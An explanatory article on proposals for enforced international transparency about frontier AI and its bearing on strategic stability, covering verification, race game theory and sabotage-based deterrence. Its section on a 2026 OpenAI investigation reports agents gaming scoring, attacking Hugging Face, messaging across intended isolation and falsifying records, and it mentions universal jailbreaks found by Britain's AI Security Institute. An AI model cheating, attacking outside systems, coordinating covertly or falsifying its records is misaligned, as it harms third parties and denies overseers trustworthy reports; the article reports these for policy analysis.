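# Enforced international transparency in AI development and strategic stability

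## What is enforced transparency in AI development, and what is strategic stability?

Enforced international transparency in AI development is a proposed arrangement under which states must disclose how they and their companies develop advanced artificial intelligence, let other states check the disclosures, and face consequences if they withhold them. It would make states report to each other, including to rivals, while domestic laws make companies report to their own government. Supporters hope it would strengthen strategic stability, a term from nuclear policy for a condition in which no state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for arms, even in a crisis. Both ideas come from Cold War arms control and fit AI imperfectly, because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses and private companies build most of it.

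### Frontier AI and the training run

The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Such a system, called a model, consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. Chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, and at each step a program adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions slightly better. The computing power used, or compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. When training ends, the developer has a file of weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

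Training is therefore unusually industrial for a stage of software development. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) points out that a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Outsiders can also measure the compute it uses. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes the size of a run as "sometimes a proxy for risk". The proxy is imperfect because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and a finished model can gain new abilities without further training when its operators let it reason for longer.

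Companies do most AI development. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley security lab, notes that most AI developers are not government bodies. A government that promised disclosure would therefore need domestic law to get information it does not hold itself.

The most extreme argument for treating AI, a commercial product, as a security matter is that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. This means a lead large enough to overcome other states' military forces. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) borrow this premise from advocates of a race to superintelligence in order to criticise the race. They explain that the premise holds only if capability jumps suddenly,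 since rivals could match gradual gains, and if the system can defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Nobody knows whether either condition will hold.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre give a more modest answer in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They observe that as military power moves into software, governments may find it harder to judge what a rival can do, and may miscalculate. Neither answer makes the whole competition an arms race. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that scholars tend to reject the arms race label because AI is not a specific weapon.

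### Strategic stability

The concept of strategic stability began with a worry about surprise attack. In a crisis between two nuclear states, each may fear that the other is about to fire. If firing first would destroy much of the opponent's arsenal, that fear is a reason to fire. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this logic at length in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The remedy that follows is an arsenal that can survive an attack, because a state that could still retaliate afterward can wait instead of firing first.

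On 1 June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union wrote this reasoning into a joint statement. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, identifies it as the first use of the term "strategic stability" that both sides had agreed on. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990), as published by the George Bush Presidential Library, the two governments said they would seek agreements that "improve survivability" and "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike", for instance by putting fewer warheads on each missile. They also named "strategic stability, transparency and predictability" together as objectives, and promised to tell each other at the beginning of every year what changes they planned in their strategic arms. They listed "unexpected technological breakthrough", along with accident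 and miscalculation, among the ways a nuclear war might begin.

Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, gives the usual two-part definition of strategic stability. Crisis stability exists when even a crisis gives neither state a reason to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability exists when neither sees a benefit in building up its nuclear forces. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that these are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears its forces would not survive an attack can use them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more within years. In Acton's best example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned in early 1962 that Washington had studied a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. The news appears to have helped persuade him to send existing missiles to Cuba.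 Worry about the survival of Soviet forces also seems to have motivated the decision that year to build many more long-range weapons.

Some officials use "strategic stability" more loosely, to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states or simply a peaceful world. Acton reports that many Chinese writers doubt the classic concept applies at all between powers as unequal as China and the United States, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to base a US–China agreement on it. Other critics object that wars have political causes and that the characteristics of missiles rarely determine whether they happen. Acton concedes this, and says strategic stability concerns only one path to war, in which leaders attack because they are afraid to wait. Even perfect transparency about AI would therefore do little to prevent a war that a leader wanted for other reasons.

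Applying strategic stability to AI also stretches the concept. Acton's definition concerns the fear that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first. A state that bombed a rival's data centres to stop it building superintelligence would be making a preventive attack, meant to deny the rival a future advantage. Katzke and Futerman connect the two cases by arguing that an AI able to disable a nuclear deterrent would threaten the survivability that the 1990 statement was meant to protect. That argument holds only if AI could do this, or if a government came to believe it could.

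### From arms control to enforced disclosure

The idea that a state might gain from military cooperation with its enemy predates the 1990 statement. In a 1960 essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Schelling argued that cooperation against surprise attack could improve a country's own military posture. A year later, he and Morton Halperin gave arms control its standard definition, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They wrote that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Their contemporary Donald Brennan added that arms control should reduce existing hazards by more than the risk the controls themselves introduce, a test that suits AI well.

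Cold War governments also used confidence-building measures, which are actions that build trust and help prevent accidental conflict without requiring anyone to give up weapons. The standard example is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) proposed such measures for military AI. The 2023 workshop listed measures for the general-purpose models that companies sell, including system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. A system card is both a voluntary publication and a confidence-building measure. The company decides whether to publish it and what to leave out, and it builds confidence between states to the extent that foreign governments believe it.

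Shoker and colleagues see it as a strength that many such measures are voluntary, because wary states will join something they can leave, and small steps can grow into formal rules. The freedom to leave is also a weakness. Even signed measures have a mixed record. The United States and China agreed on rules for military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued, according to the CNAS paper.

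Since 2024 researchers have concentrated on verification, which Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. States can do some of this without permission, by using satellites or spying, and when a state uses its own methods they are called national technical means. Cooperative verification requires the inspected state to take part. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, surveyed ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. Within months, Scher and Thiergart in effect asked how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. By July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation,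 but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues were also hopeful, but cautioned that much of the necessary technology had still to be built or tested.

Verification produces a finding, and enforcement is the response to it. A regime can have one without much of the other. Enforced transparency includes both a duty to disclose and a penalty for failing to do so, which changes how other states can respond to silence. Without that duty, a company that publishes no system card has broken no promise to a foreign government. Under an enforced regime, the parties can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself and presume that it hides a worse one, as Baker and colleagues note, using nuclear non-proliferation as their model.

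Enforced transparency does not require a world court. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the success of past agreements has depended little on their legal status and heavily on each side's fear that the other will respond in kind.

### Four things a state could disclose

"Transparency" can refer to quite different information, and arguments for one kind often fail for another.

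A state could disclose its **capabilities**, meaning what its best systems can do, including unreleased ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on internal AI capabilities, partly so that each can tell whether the other is close to a catastrophically dangerous system. Whether this would reassure either country depends on what the exchange reveals.

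**Safety practice** is how developers test and restrain their systems. For Shoker and colleagues, a model's ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. They argue that because research on the two is largely separate, states could cooperate on safety while keeping their systems' performance secret. Horowitz and Scharre similarly suggest that armed forces publish how they test AI without revealing what it can do, but they note that a rival who learns to test better may field more effective weapons.

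**Intentions** are what a state plans to do with powerful AI once it has it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses commitments about future use as a way to make preventive war less likely, and raises the concern that they could help adversaries coerce the United States. Intentions are the hardest of the four to check, because an inspector who can count chips still cannot inspect a decision that a later government has not yet made.

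The last is **compliance** with a limit or rule. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a state showing that its civilian computers are doing civilian work. Compliance is narrower than safety, though people easily confuse the two. A state could comply perfectly with a rule about compute and still run a reckless laboratory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 could tell types of missile apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable instrument shows in advance that an AI system will do harm. Baker and colleagues add that proving a run stayed below some number of operations doesn't show whether that number was sensible.

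### A working example: declaring large training runs

Daley describes a concrete agreement that can be used to test these ideas. Under it, the United States and China promise to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold may go ahead only if the state has declared it and monitors can follow it. Either country may still train as large a model as it likes, so the agreement gives each side warning of the other's large runs without limiting capability.

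National law in each country would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could request managed access, which is an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of reciprocal market access. Speed is important because a monitor who discovers a secret training run after the developer has finished and copied the model is too late to warn anyone.

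This agreement mainly provides information about compliance, one of the four kinds. It also gives a rough idea of capabilities, because the size of a training run helps predict how capable the resulting model will be. It reveals almost nothing about safety practice or intentions.

Daley acknowledges the example's assumptions. Both states expect AI development to continue, and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Each also expects the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up after a surprise to outweigh any gain from concealment. The example is simplified to two countries, but a real regime would also need the other states that host chips and cloud services. Daley also assumes, without trying to show it, that there are terms both governments would accept.

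The assumption about monopoly matters most. If a large enough lead did bring a durable and decisive advantage, warning would reduce that advantage, so the state that was behind would welcome the agreement and the leader would have little reason to sign. Katzke and Futerman derive the danger of preventive attack from the same premise, but they reach the opposite conclusion about the leader. They argue that a state racing for such an advantage invites attack and risks losing control of what it builds, so it should prefer mutual restraint, provided it can verify that its rival is holding back too. The leader's decision therefore depends largely on whether it thinks it can finish the race without either happening.

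## How can secrecy about AI lead to an arms race or a war?

A state that cannot see a rival's AI progress has reason to guess high, because overestimating it wastes money, while underestimating it could endanger the state's security. The state therefore prepares for the worse case. The rival notices the preparations, cannot tell the reason for them, and responds in the same way. Both may end up in a race or a war that neither would have chosen with better information. Supporters of transparency conclude that reliable disclosure would prevent this by showing each government that its fears were exaggerated. The argument does not apply if a rival really is about to gain an overwhelming advantage, because disclosure would then confirm the danger.

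### Overestimating a rival and building to match

The best-known example is the "missile gap". In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and American intelligence had little direct evidence of how many more would follow. That December, the US intelligence agencies jointly projected in a special National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles about a year after it fielded its first few, and 500 a year or two later. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the first American spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had 4, while the United States had about 40 missiles.

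The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, who oversaw the expansion as defense secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. Poor information does not fully explain the expansion, however, because the Kennedy administration approved much of it after satellites had disproved the missile gap. Pressure from Congress and the armed services helped keep the programme going.

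Fear of a German atomic bomb had a similar effect on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue that uncertainty about Germany's progress partly explains why the US government put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to help if he had known that Germany would fail. The paper also cites earlier modelling in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and takes more risk than a fully informed state would. In the paper's own model, however, full information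 can make a close race more dangerous.

AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile arsenals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so governments are likely to disagree about who is stronger. In the worst case, two rivals go to war, each expecting to win. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) shows how governments can either overestimate or underestimate a rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud-computing service. An actual underestimate came to light in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with considerably less money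 and hardware than American developers were using. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had not expected it.

Misjudging a rival's ambitions can be as harmful as miscounting its capabilities. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Yet Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, part of the American case for racing rests on an overestimate of China's ambitions, though outsiders cannot easily rule out a secret programme.

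### Mistaking defence for preparation to attack

A state that counts its rival's systems correctly may still misjudge their purpose. In international relations, a "security dilemma" is a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article, which Katzke and Futerman draw on, that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and weapons for defence look the same as weapons for attack. A fortress, by contrast, reassures neighbours because it cannot be used to invade them.

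Few uses of AI are purely defensive. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair its owner's networks or break into someone else's. A missile shield designed with AI would protect cities, but it would also let its owner attack without fearing retaliation.

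Private ownership adds to the confusion. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Company leaders' statements can also alarm rivals. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They think this gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry.

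Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. A rival could then see what a system is currently for, but would learn much less about whether a government might later use a civilian model for military purposes.

Sarah Kreps and her colleague Miles Brundage disagree about how long such ambiguity should last. Kreps considers the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, because states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage considers speed itself the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case for openness does not depend on her case for speed, since disclosure would also reduce ambiguity in a slow race.

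### Attacking before it is too late

A government may also attack because it fears that waiting will leave it helpless. Suppose it rates the harm of a war at 4 and the harm of falling under a rival's domination at 10. It does better by attacking if it thinks waiting is more than 40% likely to lead to domination. Secrecy forces it to guess this likelihood, so it may launch an unprovoked attack over a false alarm, or miss a real threat and perhaps end up permanently subordinate. According to AI Frontiers, a government that considers missing a real threat the worse error will be tempted to act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to strike even earlier.

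Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one arm and receives unreliable signals of its progress. In this model, the strong state's estimate of when the weaker state will finish predicts preventive war better than the fact that the weaker state is arming. For AI, that estimate is especially poor because a new algorithm can speed up a programme without any visible construction.

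Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack even a nuclear-armed rival. It could use only hacking or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the victim would prefer a limited war to a nuclear one. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. They also reject three ways the leading state might avoid attack. Rivals who did not understand the stakes would not attack, but they would not be racing either, so the leading state would have no reason to race. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay hidden. Rivals would hold back if they still expected to win, but only in a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

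Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI.

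Transparency can help prevent wars that begin because states lack information, but a war can also begin because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites work by Robert Powell (2006) showing that such a shift in power can lead to war even between fully informed states. In that case, the rising state also needs a way to make its promises believable.

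### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too, and races only because it fears the other will. They reason that racing is dangerous even for the winner, because it risks attack and loss of control, and because victory could give the few people who control the system enough power to end democracy at home. Advocates of racing often reason as if the competition were instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

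Some illustrative numbers make the difference precise. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state, with higher numbers better.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least two-thirds. Below that level, both states will race even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

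The more valuable mutual restraint is, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. If mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 4, a 22% chance is enough. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect. Inspection also lowers the confidence required. Suppose mutual restraint is still worth 4, and a state that catches its rival racing starts to race too, which leaves both with 2. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the required confidence falls from 67% to 40%.

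If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2, where *p* is the chance that the rival holds back. This exceeds the 4*p* expected from restraint for every possible *p*, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone can no longer prevent a race, but inspection still can. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. That is no better than the 4 from mutual restraint once *d* reaches one-third. At exactly one-third, a state must be certain that its rival is holding back for restraint to be worthwhile. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, two-thirds confidence is enough. When racing alone is worth 20, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 20 − 18*d*, so inspectors must catch a cheat about 89% of the time to bring that down to 4.

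The disagreement therefore depends on how much a government expects to gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who assumes huge gains must also assume huge dangers, since a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. But the gains and dangers need not grow at the same rate, and a government that trusts its own engineers may still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint.

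Information about a rival's plans could change a country's decision to build an AI system. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. If inspections lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10%, it would hold back.

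These calculations favor inspection because they assume that inspectors detect cheating early enough for the other state to catch up. They also leave out the drawbacks of inspection, such as the risk that access exposes military weaknesses.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter each other from aggressive bids for sole dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to cyberattacks on data centres and then to physical strikes. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff that rests on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, however, a state has to act before its rival finishes, so it must know what the rival is building and how close it is to finishing.

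This is why the proposal depends on rivals seeing each other's projects. Some of that visibility would come from spying. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Their main red line is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research by AI systems. They also want states to avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

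Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI projects to judge their progress. AI Frontiers argues that chips and data centres reveal little about new algorithms, and that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence services can confirm it. Rivals would have to watch many laboratories, and the spying could itself cause a crisis because spies who monitor a project can also steal its secrets. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop a determined developer.

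*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticised MAIM, questions whether the United States or China could carry out the threat, since neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better security would make matters worse, because if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes alone.

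Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. This is a fair reply, but MAIM gives governments prepared plans for sabotage, so a false alarm could do more harm than it would without MAIM. Both sides of the debate treat observation as a weak point, which strengthens the case for disclosure, although the disclosures that reassure a rival would also show it where to strike.

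In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, 60% that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60% that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a plausible prediction can become unlikely when it requires several things to happen in turn. Delaney thinks verification would be crucial to whether such a standoff could last for years, since each side would otherwise feel pressure to break out first.

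### Reassuring a rival that fears domination

A leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use its power to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States might do this if it expected to gain a decisive advantage. They are concerned with "trampling", their term for using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival.

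Ordinary promises can fail for two reasons. A penalty that matters to the United States today may mean little once AI has made it far richer and stronger. American intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and because overwhelming power can tempt people who did not want it before.

An expensive gesture does not necessarily prove that a state will show restraint. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it will pay for the gesture too, wait until it has the advantage and then use it. Paying to mobilise troops can show resolve in a crisis, however, because a bluffing state might not bear the expense. In the paper's formal model, a promise of restraint backed by a penalty works only if the penalty is at least as large as the aggressive state's gain from dominance. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips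 in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They accept that this is far outside current policy, and that a sufficiently powerful state might take the chips back by force.

A stronger method would be to build AI systems that cannot or will not help with an attack. Rivals would have to confirm that the systems they knew about had this limit and that no secret systems lacked it. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even if both checks succeeded, a research system that looked safe could invent weapons that work without the system's help.

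*Demonstrating Restraint* is more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. Rivals will fear trampling only if they believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it against them. If a rival thought each of these was 50% likely given the ones before, it would put the overall danger at 12.5%, well below the 40% at which attacking was worthwhile in the earlier example. Modest reassurance might then be enough. This complicates the argument that secrecy causes war, because doubt about American capabilities may help keep a rival from attacking, and disclosure could remove that doubt. Even a gesture of restraint can reveal information. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons are close.

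### Is a decisive advantage plausible?

James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence. An attacker would need to disable nearly all of an opponent's weapons in an operation it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Delaney considers a speculative attack in which miniature drones block missile launchers, and concludes that dozens of warheads might survive, which would be enough to deter most governments.

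The lead might also be too short. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether one state could pull far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close. Rendall and colleagues caution more generally against predicting what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent. They compare people who make such predictions to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

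Fearon's objections make a quick disarming strike look unlikely, but a mistaken fear of a rival's decisive advantage could still cause a war. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Disclosure would only partly correct mistaken fears. It could show that a rival's present systems cannot find submarines, but inspectors cannot determine what unbuilt systems will be able to do.

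### Would leaders believe what they are shown?

A state that fears sabotage has a reason to look weaker than it is. AI Frontiers suggests that China, for example, might spread false information to understate its progress, perhaps with AI's help. A government that expects such deception will discount reassuring evidence. Leaders' existing opinions also affect how they interpret accurate information. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might see American progress clearly and still misjudge its importance.

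The missile gap shows how hard such opinions are to change. Before the satellites, American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found little sign of a large missile force. Some officials concluded that the missiles must be in places the planes had not photographed. Even in September 1961, Air Force intelligence rejected the new estimate and kept to a much higher figure. Most other agencies changed their minds once they had broad coverage from cameras that the United States controlled. A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but the images would not show what the chips inside are computing.

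## Would disclosure make AI systems safer?

Disclosure might calm a rival without making anyone's AI systems safer, so its effect on safety needs separate evidence. Supporters argue that outsiders could find faults that a developer missed or hid, that every developer could learn from one developer's accident, and that a country that saw its rival taking precautions would have less reason to drop its own. There is decent evidence that outside scrutiny and shared accident reports help, though much of it comes from other industries. The claim that rivals would match each other's precautions is supported almost entirely by argument rather than evidence.

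The safety–performance trade-off is the choice a developer makes between care and speed in a race. Suppose a company has trained a model and could spend three months looking for dangerous behaviour before using it. The delay would cost money, and a rival may take the lead in the meantime. Tests also use computing power that could go towards building a bigger model. If a badly tested system could harm everyone while the winner keeps most of the reward, competitors will take more risk than they would if they could agree on a pace.

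Some safety work does not reduce a model's performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both safer and more capable. Developers will adopt such techniques without a treaty, so disclosure matters more for precautions that slow them down.

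### What outsiders found at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then let in two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days on site over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

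They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the automated scoring worked rather than to steal answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified part of the record, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. A foreign government worried about another country's AI would want to know about such behavior and could not detect it by satellite.

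The visits also showed how outsiders can check whether a disclosure is complete. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, the company provided a broader set of 1,196. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. International inspectors would need a similar check, because a state can omit whatever it wants to hide.

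OpenAI was running its own investigation at the same time, so it is hard to say how much METR found that the company would have missed. OpenAI also set the dates under review and could remove non-public information, although METR says its report notes any removal that mattered to the conclusions. The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, so the investigation explains what the agents did but does not establish whether they could do it again.

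METR also acknowledges that while drafting the report it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. Requiring companies to let investigators in would largely remove the worry, because investigators would no longer need an invitation.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models more routinely. Its staff look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The technology news site DIGIT, describing the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by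 AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan credits work with developers for finding and fixing vulnerabilities before wide use. That is plausible, but companies also had commercial reasons to strengthen their safeguards, and the 40-fold figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

Such testing still depends on goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in the country's rules.

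### Does a duty to disclose change what developers do?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. Most developers publish some results from tests of abilities and risks. However, they give few details of their methods, seldom involve outsiders and make the results hard to reproduce, so a foreign government would have to take most of these results on trust.

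Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average. The code may have made them more open, or companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign it.

Evidence on whether reporting duties make AI developers more careful is scarce, but there is a good study from mining. In 2010 the US Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines that the rule did not cover, and reported in 2017 that the rule had reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%. It also reduced labour productivity by about 0.9%, a small example of the trade-off between safety and performance. The reporting requirement evidently changed behaviour even though the same records were already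 public elsewhere. However, most of the dangers from advanced AI are much harder to count than injuries in a mine.

OpenAI slowed frontier development after the Hugging Face attack while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The attack would have given the company reason to do this even if METR had never visited, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure alone.

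### Learning from other people's accidents

Aviation shows the value of sharing safety lessons. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

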